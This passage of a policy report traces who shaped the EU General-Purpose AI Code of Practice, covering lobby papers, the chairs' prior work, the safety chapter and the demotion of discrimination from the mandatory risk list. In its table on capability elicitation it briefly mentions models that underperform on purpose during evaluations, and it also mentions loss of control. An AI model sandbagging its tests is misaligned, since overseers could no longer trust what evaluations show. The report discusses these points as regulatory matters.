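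Germany's lobby register is less selective. Companies that lobby the federal government or parliament record their papers there, with the date and recipient of each. Google's entry on the Code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2024), lists six papers. Microsoft's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024), lists nine, six of which predate the final text. That entry covers the AI Act as a whole, so some of the papers may have nothing to do with the Code.

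| Date sent | Company | Length in pages | Recipient in Germany | Next version of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Google | 11 | Economics ministry | First draft |
| 13 December 2024 | Microsoft | 4 | Economics ministry | Second draft |
| 15 January 2025 | Google | 102 | Economics ministry | Third draft |
| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft | 10 and 2 (two papers) | Economics ministry | Third draft |
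| 17 February 2025 | Google | 7 and 2 (two papers) | Finance ministry | Third draft |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | 1 | Members of the Bundestag | Third draft |
| 25 February 2025 | Google | 7 | Digital and transport ministry | Third draft |
| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft | 5 | Economics ministry | Final text |
| 6 June 2025 | Microsoft | 8 | Economics ministry | Final text |
| 23 June 2025 | Microsoft | 3 | Economics ministry | Final text |

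The dates allow simple hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Microsoft sent its first paper only six days before the second draft appeared, so the paper is unlikely to have caused anything in that draft. Google sent its longest paper on the day comments on the second draft were due. The paper's date and length are consistent with it being a copy of Google's comments to the AI Office, although the register does not describe it that way.

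None of the recipients was a chair. For one of these papers to change the Code, a German official or politician would have had to take up the request and pass it on, for example through the AI Board. A paper in the register proves that a company held a position by a certain date, but not that the drafters knew of it. Google's entry contains nothing later than February 2025. The company may have stopped writing to German officials about the Code, but it could still have raised the same points in Brussels.

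For copyright, Peukert's list of meetings adds dates and subjects for private contacts with one of the chairs.

### The documents that are missing

The most valuable missing documents are the full survey responses. The European Commission promised respondents confidentiality in its feedback form for the first draft. It asked them to rate each measure on a four-point scale, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and to identify themselves as one of eleven types of stakeholder. With the complete responses, a researcher could count how many providers, rightsholders or civil society groups wanted to remove a measure and compare this with what the chairs did. The responses would often show whether a company was alone in making a request. In the invented example, that made a difference of 20 percentage points.

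The form also asked providers which kinds of information about their models would be costliest to document, and which they would prefer not to make public. Their answers would show their wishes on disclosure more directly than press releases would. The answers on systemic risk may be less informative because those text boxes allowed only 500 characters, compared with 2,000 for transparency and copyright, though respondents could attach longer documents.

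The minutes of the provider workshops, even without names, would help trace requests that companies made only orally. The contractors' summaries, the unpublished drafts and the Commission's comments on them would supply more of the missing evidence. The unpublished drafts would be especially useful for the final round, when four months of changes appeared all at once. Together, these documents would come close to the drafting log that a doubly decisive test requires.

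### Three grades of attribution

So much information is missing that percentages for real clauses would suggest a precision nobody has, so this report uses three verbal grades instead. Each grade applies to a claim that a particular actor caused a particular change, or kept a particular clause in the Code.

- Well supported: the actor made the request before the chairs finished the text, the new wording follows it closely, and specific evidence makes the rival explanations clearly less likely. Such evidence could be a statement from the chairs, or a distinctive phrase that appears in only one submission.
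- Plausible: the timing and content fit, but at least one rival explanation fits about as well. Several actors can have a plausible claim to the same change.
- Unsupported: there is no known earlier request, the text does not match it, or a rival explanation accounts for the change clearly better. A claim also belongs here if it rests only on the word of someone with an interest in the answer.

An unsupported claim may still be true, particularly if it concerns model providers, whose oral requests are mostly unknown. It is harder to show that an actor saved a clause than that it changed one, because this also requires evidence that the chairs might otherwise have removed the clause.

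## How much of the safety content was the chairs' own work?

The main ideas in the final safety chapter were already in the first draft, which the chairs published before stakeholders had a draft to comment on. Comments on the drafts therefore can't explain how these ideas got into the Code, though they may explain why some survived and others changed. In the autumn of 2024, the chairs selected and arranged existing ideas. Some of the chairs had argued for them in earlier papers, and several AI companies had already adopted them.

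The first draft is a useful baseline, but it does not show what the chairs would have written alone. By the time it was published, about six weeks after their appointment on 30 September, they had the consultation responses and had met the model providers. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists the literature on AI governance, international approaches and the EU's earlier Code of Practice on Disinformation among the chairs' influences.

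### From the first draft to the final text

The chairs built the first draft's safety rules around a Safety and Security Framework, a company's written policy for managing systemic risks. The company would identify the risks its model might pose and analyse how each could lead to harm. It would sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", with at least one tier for risks that would be intolerable without safeguards. For each tier, it would describe the necessary safeguards and the conditions under which it would stop development or withdraw the model.

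For example, a company might define a tier for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It might then promise not to release such a model until it had installed filters against dangerous requests and protected the model from theft.

The draft also covered the evidence behind these decisions. Companies would run "best-in-class" evaluations with thorough capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or extra training. Without this, a test could make a model look less capable than it is. Companies would also collect evidence during training, repeat relevant evaluations at least every six months after release, and ensure sufficient testing by independent experts before deployment.

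All of these ideas remain in some form in the final chapter. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, hosts the full text on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Idea | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company policy on assessing and reducing risk, with a yearly review | "State-of-the-art" policy, with a review every 12 months or sooner if events undermine it |
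| Risk tiers | Tiers of severity, including one for risk that is intolerable without safeguards | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Evaluations | "Best-in-class", with high scientific rigour | "At least state-of-the-art", with a definition of rigour |
| Capability elicitation | Draw out the model's full capabilities | Match what likely misusers could achieve, and guard against models that underperform on purpose |
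| Evidence during training | At regular milestones, such as every fourfold increase in effective compute | Lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies |
| Forecasts | Best-effort estimates of when a model will show signs of systemic risk | Estimates, with reasons, of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Independent assessment | "Sufficient" expert testing before deployment | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions |

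Effective compute is a measure of training computation that also takes better algorithms into account.

According to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the second draft kept the overall structure of the first. Some passages hardly changed in eight months. The first draft lists seven kinds of evaluation, including human uplift studies, which test whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait. The final text lists the same seven in the same order and adds one. Comments on a draft may have helped keep such a passage in the text, but they did not prompt it.

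The switch from "best-in-class" to "state-of-the-art" evaluations is harder to interpret, but the wording of the Act explains it better than lobbying does. Article 55 already requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The final glossary also defines that term as going beyond best practice, which suggests the switch was not a concession.

One rule became stricter. Under the first draft, a company that had met its own conditions for stopping could still set out a way to continue, such as presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final text removes that option and lets a company proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. Safety groups had reason to welcome this, but the change alone does not show that they caused it.

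In other places, the final text commits companies to less than the first draft did. The first draft contained a promise to try to make the best safety evaluations and tools widely accessible. In the final text, sharing appears only in the introductory recitals, where companies recognise its advantages.

The final text also reduces several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The first draft, from November 2024, already contained the basic idea. Its preamble states that comprehensive measures are less necessary when a new model is likely to have the same capabilities as models already deployed safely. Companies may well have shaped the exemption's details, but later lobbying is unlikely to explain all of it, because the chairs had already accepted its reasoning.

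### How the AI Office chose the chairs

The AI Office had apparently not planned to give independent experts such a large role. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* describes reports that the Commission would leave the drafting to providers and a consulting firm, and the alarm they caused among non-governmental organisations. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office first leaned towards a closed process and changed course after "substantive public and political pressure".

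Civil society's claim to have helped bring about independent chairs is plausible. If it is correct, their pressure may have affected the safety content more than any later comment on a clause. But CSIS does not attribute the pressure for independent chairs to particular groups, and the idea may instead have come from the Code of Practice on Disinformation. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, by Zenner and Kutterer, says the AI Office used its experience with that code as a blueprint. After auditors criticised the code's 2018 version, the Commission pushed its participants to appoint an independent academic as chair.

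Zenner and Kutterer's article could not have caused the new arrangement, because it appeared in August 2024, after the AI Office had already invited experts to apply. At most, it could have affected who got the posts. Zenner and Kutterer called the chairs the "de facto pen holders", stressed the chairs' independence and recommended appointing several internationally renowned experts. Kutterer advised SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, and Zenner worked for Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament.

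Voss and two other members, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission in September how it was selecting the chairs. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the Commission had still not answered when it announced the names on 30 September.

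The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) lists the selection criteria as expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. The chairs specified in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that independence included having no financial interests. These criteria do not explain why the AI Office chose these thirteen over other qualified applicants.

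| Name | Role | Background at appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | AI researcher and director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Stanford researcher on the effects of general-purpose AI models |
| Alexander Peukert | Co-chair, copyright | Law professor in Frankfurt |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright | Law professor in Ottawa |
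| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Oxford researcher on standards for the most advanced AI |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Systems designer, formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal |
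| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Cambridge doctoral candidate and former UK government adviser |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | Researcher on AI regulation, formerly seconded to the UK Cabinet Office |
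| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | Stanford doctoral candidate in technical AI governance |

The last nine people in the table wrote the safety chapter. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl had helped to build its technical teams. Privitera was the lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. By choosing these people, the AI Office made it likely that the Code would rely heavily on testing models for dangerous capabilities, whatever stakeholders wrote afterwards.

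This may be why *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the lobby paper in the German register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". The description implies that one side of the dispute was writing the rules. The paper is unsigned and may be Google's, but Google and Microsoft both registered two-page papers in February 2025, so its length does not settle who wrote it.

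The phrase is wrong for most of the chairs, who had applied as independent experts and worked at universities or research institutes. It has some basis for Privitera, who ran a non-profit, and Ziosi, who had founded one. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the European technology think tank interface, calls the thirteen "leading scientists", which is not quite right either, since the group included law professors and a former politician.

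A fairer version of the objection is that several of the safety chairs already favoured a particular approach to regulation. Their earlier publications support this claim.

### What the chairs had already argued

Bengio and Anderljung co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) with Shevlane and others. The paper recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully, then using the results to decide on training and deployment. The Code's first draft has separate lists of "dangerous model capabilities" and "dangerous model propensities". Weapon acquisition, long-horizon planning and situational awareness are in both the draft's list of capabilities and the paper's.

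In *Frontier AI Regulation*, also from 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny, deployment decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. The first draft contains all four. In *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specified safety measures if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The chairs used the same term in the first draft to explain how safeguards could be proportionate to risk.

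These papers strongly suggest that Bengio and Anderljung would have wanted much of this content even without lobbying. The evidence for the other safety chairs is less direct. Ziosi's research on standards and Reuel's on technical governance fit the subject, but working in a field is weaker evidence than publishing a proposal.

The chairs stated six drafting principles in November 2024. They wanted the Code to follow EU values, fit the AI Act and international approaches, be proportionate to the risks and to the size of the company, adapt to new technology, and support what they called the "AI safety ecosystem". By the third draft, they had replaced that phrase with a longer one about "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI" and added a seventh principle, under which companies could gain recognition for less burdensome methods that were at least as safe. The new principle suited both companies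 and the Commission, which had begun to promise simpler rules, so either could have prompted it.

### Where the chairs were still looking for answers

The chairs included open questions in the first draft on points they had not settled. They asked what the tiers of severity should be and whether "severity" was the right word. They also asked how to define scientific rigour, which security standards should apply, how providers could monitor models that anyone can download, and when independent assessment was appropriate. Stakeholders had a better chance of supplying new content on these points than where the chairs already had a firm proposal.

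The final text answers several of the questions. It drops the word "severity" and defines the tiers mainly by what a model can do. It describes rigorous results as ones that are accurate within the test, hold outside it, and can be reproduced by others.

The security requirements contain the clearest trace of an outside organisation. Companies must protect their models against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, had described one category of attacker in almost the same way, with the budget in dollars. The final text names the report as relevant guidance.

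There is therefore good evidence that the chairs took this definition from RAND's work. It is less clear whether RAND lobbied for it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists RAND among those involved in the process, but the chairs could have taken the definition from a public report anyway.

### How much came from existing company practice

Article 56 required the drafting to take account of international approaches, and the first draft closely resembled one of them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to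 develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

The two texts are also similar in their details. The first draft's tier for risk that is intolerable "absent appropriate safeguards" closely resembles the Seoul threshold. Under both texts, companies should also explain how outsiders such as governments will be involved in their decisions.

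The chairs probably also took a figure in the first draft from Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, or from research that discussed it. They suggested every fourfold increase in effective compute as an example of a milestone during training. Anthropic's policy had used the same interval, whereas OpenAI's framework used a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. The match is not evidence that Anthropic asked for the figure, and the final text does not include it.

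By the third draft, the chairs listed "industry best practice" and providers' experience among the things that informed their work. The first draft's list included neither.

Good evidence supports the claim that the chairs drew on existing practice for the framework, the tiers and the conditions for stopping, but it is less clear that they would have left these out without it. Bengio and Anderljung had published similar ideas before the Seoul summit, and their co-authors on the 2023 evaluation paper included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers and companies had developed this approach partly together, so it cannot be credited to either group alone.

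The chairs' own contribution is more likely to be in what they added to the Seoul commitments. Under the first draft, companies would send the AI Office the same safety reports they used internally, before making the decisions that depended on them. They would also make their boards responsible for overseeing systemic risk and assess every year whether they were following their own frameworks. The Act accounts for part of this. Recital 114, which the chairs cited, mentions accountability, governance processes and monitoring after release, but in much less detail.

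Existing practice also helps to explain why the core of the chapter survived. Companies that had signed up to safety frameworks in Seoul could hardly call them unworkable a few months later. The unsigned lobby paper attacks mandatory third-party assessments, frequent reports, performance indicators and disclosure rules, but it contains no objection to safety frameworks or risk tiers as such. A commenter on *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that most of the Code, apart from the copyright section, was in line with companies' responsible scaling policies, which made signing "more reasonable".

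### What safety groups can claim

Safety groups could influence the chapter through the 2024 consultation and the working groups, but in their known public statements they mostly describe taking part rather than causing particular changes. The LessWrong commenter, who worked for a safety organisation, wrote that many such groups had "supported" the Code. The FAR.AI talk names METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the leading organisations in the process, but also notes that all Western developers of the most advanced models were involved.

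Nicolas Moës, who directed The Future Society, discussed the drafting in a contribution published by the industry association CCIA Europe. He called for clear EU guidelines on safety and fundamental rights and stressed the need to include civil society. His colleague Amin Oueslati warned in 2025 that US companies were weakening the Code. In these statements, neither man claimed that safety groups had succeeded, and Oueslati's warning suggests that they did not control the process.

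Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain also commented on the terms of access. Kutterer's article for independent chairs connects SaferAI to the debate only through her advisory role. The Future of Life Institute published the final text in several languages, but that doesn't show that it helped write the text. None of this supports crediting any of the four groups with a specific safety clause.

Even a consultation response that closely matched the first draft would be weak evidence of influence, because the groups and the chairs often agreed beforehand. In July 2024, Reuel and colleagues published *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey of what regulators and researchers would need to be able to check about AI systems. Its co-authors included Bengio, Anderljung and Rajkumar, as well as Moës of The Future Society. If The Future Society had then asked for better evaluations in the consultation,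 the chairs would probably have included them anyway.

The groups may have had more influence over what stayed in. CSIS reported that civil society organisations were trying to make the obligations stricter and more detailed while industry pushed back. Without pressure from civil society, the chairs might have given up more in later drafts. This is plausible for the chapter as a whole, but each clause would need separate evidence.

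### What the chairs have said about their choices

The chairs' own explanations are general. According to the European Commission, they concentrated in the second draft on clarifying the text, adding essential detail and making the duties proportionate, for example to a company's size. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website with the full text, also has two sets of questions and answers and an explainer, which the chairs wrote because many stakeholders had asked about the same points.

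Alongside the final text, the nine safety chairs published a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which clauses these affected. They considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

Most of the statement lists what the chairs wanted from the Commission. They asked for regular updates to the chapter, for example every two years, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and a team to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They wrote that the Commission seemed to lack the capacity to do this. Such open criticism suggests the chairs were not simply writing down what the AI Office wanted, although it does not show how far they could resist it while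 drafting.

In their statement, the chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. This assumption helps explain why they thought such detailed rules were proportionate. They worried that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the Commission to make clear that the duties applied only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

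## Why did discrimination and other fundamental-rights risks leave the mandatory list?

The chairs' view that systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced models was central to the most disputed change in the safety rules. In the first two drafts, large-scale discrimination was on the mandatory list of risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a second list with weaker duties. Google and Microsoft had wanted this change. Campaigners attributed it to lobbying, while the chairs gave a legal reason.

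### The list in the four texts

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
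| Manipulation | Mandatory, including disinformation | Mandatory, without disinformation | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Second list | Example of a risk to consider |
| Privacy violations | Example of a risk companies "may" add | Second list | Second list | Example of a risk to consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Second list | Second list | Example of a risk to consider |
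| Number of mandatory risks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Discrimination was the only fundamental-rights risk that ever had its own entry on the mandatory list. Privacy was never on it, and *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned privacy infringements and surveillance only as examples of further risks. In that draft, the chairs asked stakeholders how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In December 2024, they put all of these on a new second list, headed "Additional risks for consideration".

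The entry on manipulation also covered some rights, and the chairs narrowed it. At first it included election interference, disinformation and loss of trust in the media, but by December the chairs had cut the last two. In March 2025, they redefined manipulation as getting people to make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, and removed elections from the entry. The final version mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights again, but only as a possible result of manipulation.

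### How binding each version was

| Text | Mandatory list | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Companies "will treat the following as systemic risks" | They "may identify further systemic risks" |
| Second draft | They "commit to treating the following as systemic risks" | They "commit to considering" the second list in one passage, but are only "invited to draw from" it in another |
| Third draft | They "shall select" the listed risks | They "shall additionally select" other risks that are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
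| Final text | They "will identify" the four specified risks | They "will identify" others through a set process |

"Will", "commit" and "shall" mean that a company that signs is making a firm promise, while "may" and "invited" do not. So the duty to look for other risks became firmer from draft to draft, even as the mandatory list got shorter.

Under the third draft, a company had to select a risk from the second list if it met the conditions, but critics usually described the draft differently. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the second category of risks had gone from "additional" to "optional". The chairs encouraged this reading. In their summary of changes in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

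The conditions also gave companies a lot of discretion. For every risk on the mandatory list, a company had to write at least one scenario explaining how the harm could happen and make its best efforts to find numerical indicators of the danger. For discrimination, it could avoid this work by concluding that the risk was not specific to its model's most advanced capabilities. The company would make this judgement first, though the AI Office could dispute it because the Act's duties apply whatever the Code contains.

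Moving discrimination to the second list therefore weakened the duty considerably without making it purely voluntary.

### What stakeholders wanted before the third draft

Civil society groups had asked the chairs to strengthen the discrimination entry. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation in Brussels, called the first draft's priorities "backwards". It expected companies to concentrate on the listed risks. At the time, it saw little evidence that AI models added much to the existing risks of cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas researchers had already documented bias in models on the market. It cited several studies, including one on race and gender bias in how GPT models handled hiring.

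CDT Europe wanted to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry. It thought "large-scale" might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom discrimination law is particularly meant to protect. It objected to "illegal" because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to AI models. It proposed that the entry instead cover bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

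The chairs kept both words. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* even moved "illegal" into the heading and excluded the intentional misuse of models. But it also added "high-stakes automated decision systems" as an example, which is close to CDT Europe's proposal. It is plausible that CDT Europe contributed to this, although automated decisions are an obvious example of where discrimination matters. The organisation posted its comments in December 2024, after the 28 November deadline, but had presumably sent them to the AI Office earlier.

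The organisation had also asked the chairs to add privacy violations, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the systemic risks. All four appeared on the second list in December. The chairs had already been considering these subjects, so the request may have influenced their decision without being the main reason for it.

Rights groups sometimes wanted shorter or narrower entries. CDT Europe warned that companies might censor legitimate speech if the Code treated "disinformation" as a systemic risk, because people disagree about what counts as disinformation. It also feared that broad rules on biological and chemical risks could obstruct research. The second draft's entry on manipulation no longer mentioned disinformation, and the chairs added a note protecting legitimate scientific research. Both changes fit CDT Europe's comments at least as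 well as they fit any known company request from that stage.

Another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), wanted the Code to explicitly recognise "fundamental rights violations at scale" as systemic risks. The chairs did not add such an entry.

Companies did not all agree either. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, criticised the first draft's selection of risks in its *EU AI Act* (2024), published a week before the second draft. After the third draft, it objected in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the chairs had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency, which it worried about on behalf of smaller organisations.

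Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for discrimination to be demoted from the mandatory list. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that obtained confidential papers from both companies, concluded that corporate lobbying had weakened the Code on this point.

The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied a common source, such as a trade association's paper, so their two requests count for little more than one. The match does not show that the chairs adopted the companies' wording.

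The papers went to member states, so a government would have had to pass the request on to the chairs. The companies could also have raised it in the provider workshops, so the chairs probably knew what Google and Microsoft wanted, but it is harder to tell whether they acted on it.

### The chairs' legal argument

In March 2025, the chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading, discrimination, however serious, is not specific to the most advanced models, because much weaker ones can also rank job applicants with foreign names lower.

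The chairs were already using this argument before they heard from Google and Microsoft in early 2025. In December 2024, they listed specificity to high-impact capabilities first among their considerations. The AI Office was also concerned about the list by then. In a box in the second draft, it pointed out that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code, and suggested that the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines.

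The wording of the December entry also made discrimination vulnerable to this argument. The chairs described manipulation as "specific to high-impact capabilities of models" such as autonomy and persuasion. But they attributed discrimination to model "propensities", meaning tendencies such as bias. The discrimination entry did not mention capabilities, although the Act's definition refers to them.

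Yet the chairs already knew the definition in December, when they put discrimination on the mandatory list. The Act did not change before March, so the definition alone cannot explain why they changed their minds. They may have studied the definition more carefully once they had more time, the AI Office's lawyers may have insisted on a stricter reading, or companies may have persuaded them. The published explanation is compatible with all three.

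The chairs' second reason was that some of the omitted risks, though serious, were better handled by other rules, including the Act's chapters on AI systems and the EU's data protection law. This is reasonable for discrimination, which often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model. The company that builds a hiring tool may be better able to test it than the company that trained the underlying model.

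However, the chairs did not apply this reasoning consistently. The Act already bans certain manipulative AI practices, and the third draft's entry on manipulation refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. But manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, so an overlap with other rules was evidently not enough to remove a risk.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes the chairs' legal argument. It calls their reading "a narrow interpretation of the AI Act" because that reading requires a causal link between high-impact capabilities and a risk. It also cites Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

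Both sides have a legal point. The binding definition requires a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can only help to interpret that definition. But "specific" need not mean that weaker models are harmless. Employers may trust a very capable model with decisions they would never leave to a weak one, and if thousands of them use the same model, its bias would do damage on a scale that a weaker model could not reach. The Act therefore allowed the chairs to demote discrimination but did not clearly require it.

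The chairs kept to their narrow reading after the text was final. In their joint statement on it, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. By then they no longer had to negotiate the wording with anyone, so it is more likely that they believed the argument, whoever first put it to them.

### Two checks on the lobbying explanation

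The chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list in the final text, although Microsoft had asked them to remove it. Microsoft made the request in April 2025, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, arguing partly that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities. Its place in the final list suggests that the chairs did not simply follow the largest companies' wishes when deciding which risks to remove.

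This is good evidence that the chairs did not always accept the companies' legal argument, but it is weaker evidence about their decision on discrimination. Microsoft's paper on manipulation came a month after the third draft, when the chairs had already faced protests about the shorter list. They could have given way on discrimination in March and become more cautious afterwards. They may also have thought that manipulation was different, since a more capable model can be much more persuasive but is not necessarily more biased.

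The handling of automated AI research, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI development, is a second check on whether the safety chairs were merely protecting their own field at the expense of rights. Safety researchers typically worry about this risk, so chairs protecting their field would have had good reason to keep it separate. Instead, they made it part of "loss of human oversight" as early as December. It was the first risk to lose its own entry, so the chairs were already shortening the list before they demoted discrimination.

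Automated AI research lost its heading but remained mandatory as part of another risk. Companies still had to consider whether a model's ability to do such research could make AI development unpredictable. Discrimination had no comparable place in the third draft. The closest thing was a reference, under manipulation, to exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. That would cover a scam aimed at a particular minority but not a biased hiring tool.

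The chairs credited stakeholders with one change to the mandatory list. They renamed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders had found the original label clearer. They did not credit stakeholders with the demotion of discrimination. That is only slight evidence against lobbying, because the chairs would have been less willing to publicize a concession to Google and Microsoft than a change of label.

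It is plausible that the two companies contributed to the demotion, but the evidence is thin. They wanted the result, they had ways to reach the chairs, and the campaign groups linked the companies' papers to it. But the chairs' explanation relies on a phrase from the Act, so its resemblance to a company's argument is weak evidence of who influenced whom. The chairs' own legal judgement and the AI Office's advice explain the change about as well, as does the need to win signatures, since a shorter list meant less work for companies still deciding whether to sign.

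### The protests at the third draft

Civil society groups argued in the *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that the demotion would limit external evaluators to the risks that providers had identified, and would let providers refuse to tell European developers about risks they had not selected. A company building a recruitment tool on someone else's model, for instance, might not learn what the provider knew about the model's bias.

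The signatories of the joint letter also worried that drafters of future technical standards might use the Code as a model and find fundamental rights there only as background information. This was a practical worry because the Code was meant to serve as a stopgap until EU standards for general-purpose AI models existed.

Their appeal to international consensus was less convincing. They cited the international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio, which describes biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse material as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. This shows the harms are real, but the chairs could reply that if existing models already cause them, they are not specific to the most advanced models.

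The quotation would have been more useful under the second draft's criteria, when recognition in international frameworks was one of the practical considerations for listing a risk. The chairs deleted these considerations in March because they might change or depend on a company's circumstances. The deletion made evidence of existing harm less relevant and the legal test more important.

Some of the people who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Council of member-state governments addressed that legal test in a letter to Virkkunen at the Commission. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become entirely voluntary, and insisted that they had never intended this and that such risks were systemic. "Entirely voluntary" was too strong a description of the third draft. The letter still deserves some weight as evidence of what the negotiators had wanted,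 although its signatories had an interest in defending the broader reading and did not include everyone who had agreed the wording.

CAIDP, which had taken part in three of the four working groups, protested that the text was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the drafting process. The first draft had covered matters close to its work, such as disinformation and trust in the media, but the chairs later removed them from the mandatory list. By leaving, the group sent a stronger public signal than it could have with more comments, but gave up any remaining chance to influence the text from inside.

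### Did the protests change the final text?

The protesters did not get discrimination back on the mandatory list. Samwald and colleagues name the same four risks in the final safety chapter as in the third draft. But they rewrote the rules for identifying other risks, and several of the changes favour fundamental rights.

Companies must now start with five broad types of risk: "risks to fundamental rights" and risks to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. They must compile a list of possible systemic risks from these types, and they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination and privacy. They must also take account of past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers. The heading "for potential consideration" no longer appears.

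Suppose a company is assessing a new model that employers might use to screen job applications. Under the final text, it would:

1. put discrimination on its list of possible risks;
2. examine the nature and sources of the risk, including the model's bias and how many people it could affect;
3. decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

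If the answer to all three parts of the last step is yes, the company must treat discrimination like any other systemic risk by writing scenarios, testing the model and reducing the risk to an acceptable level. It can skip this work if it concludes that weaker models would discriminate just as much, but it cannot skip it for cyber offence on those grounds.

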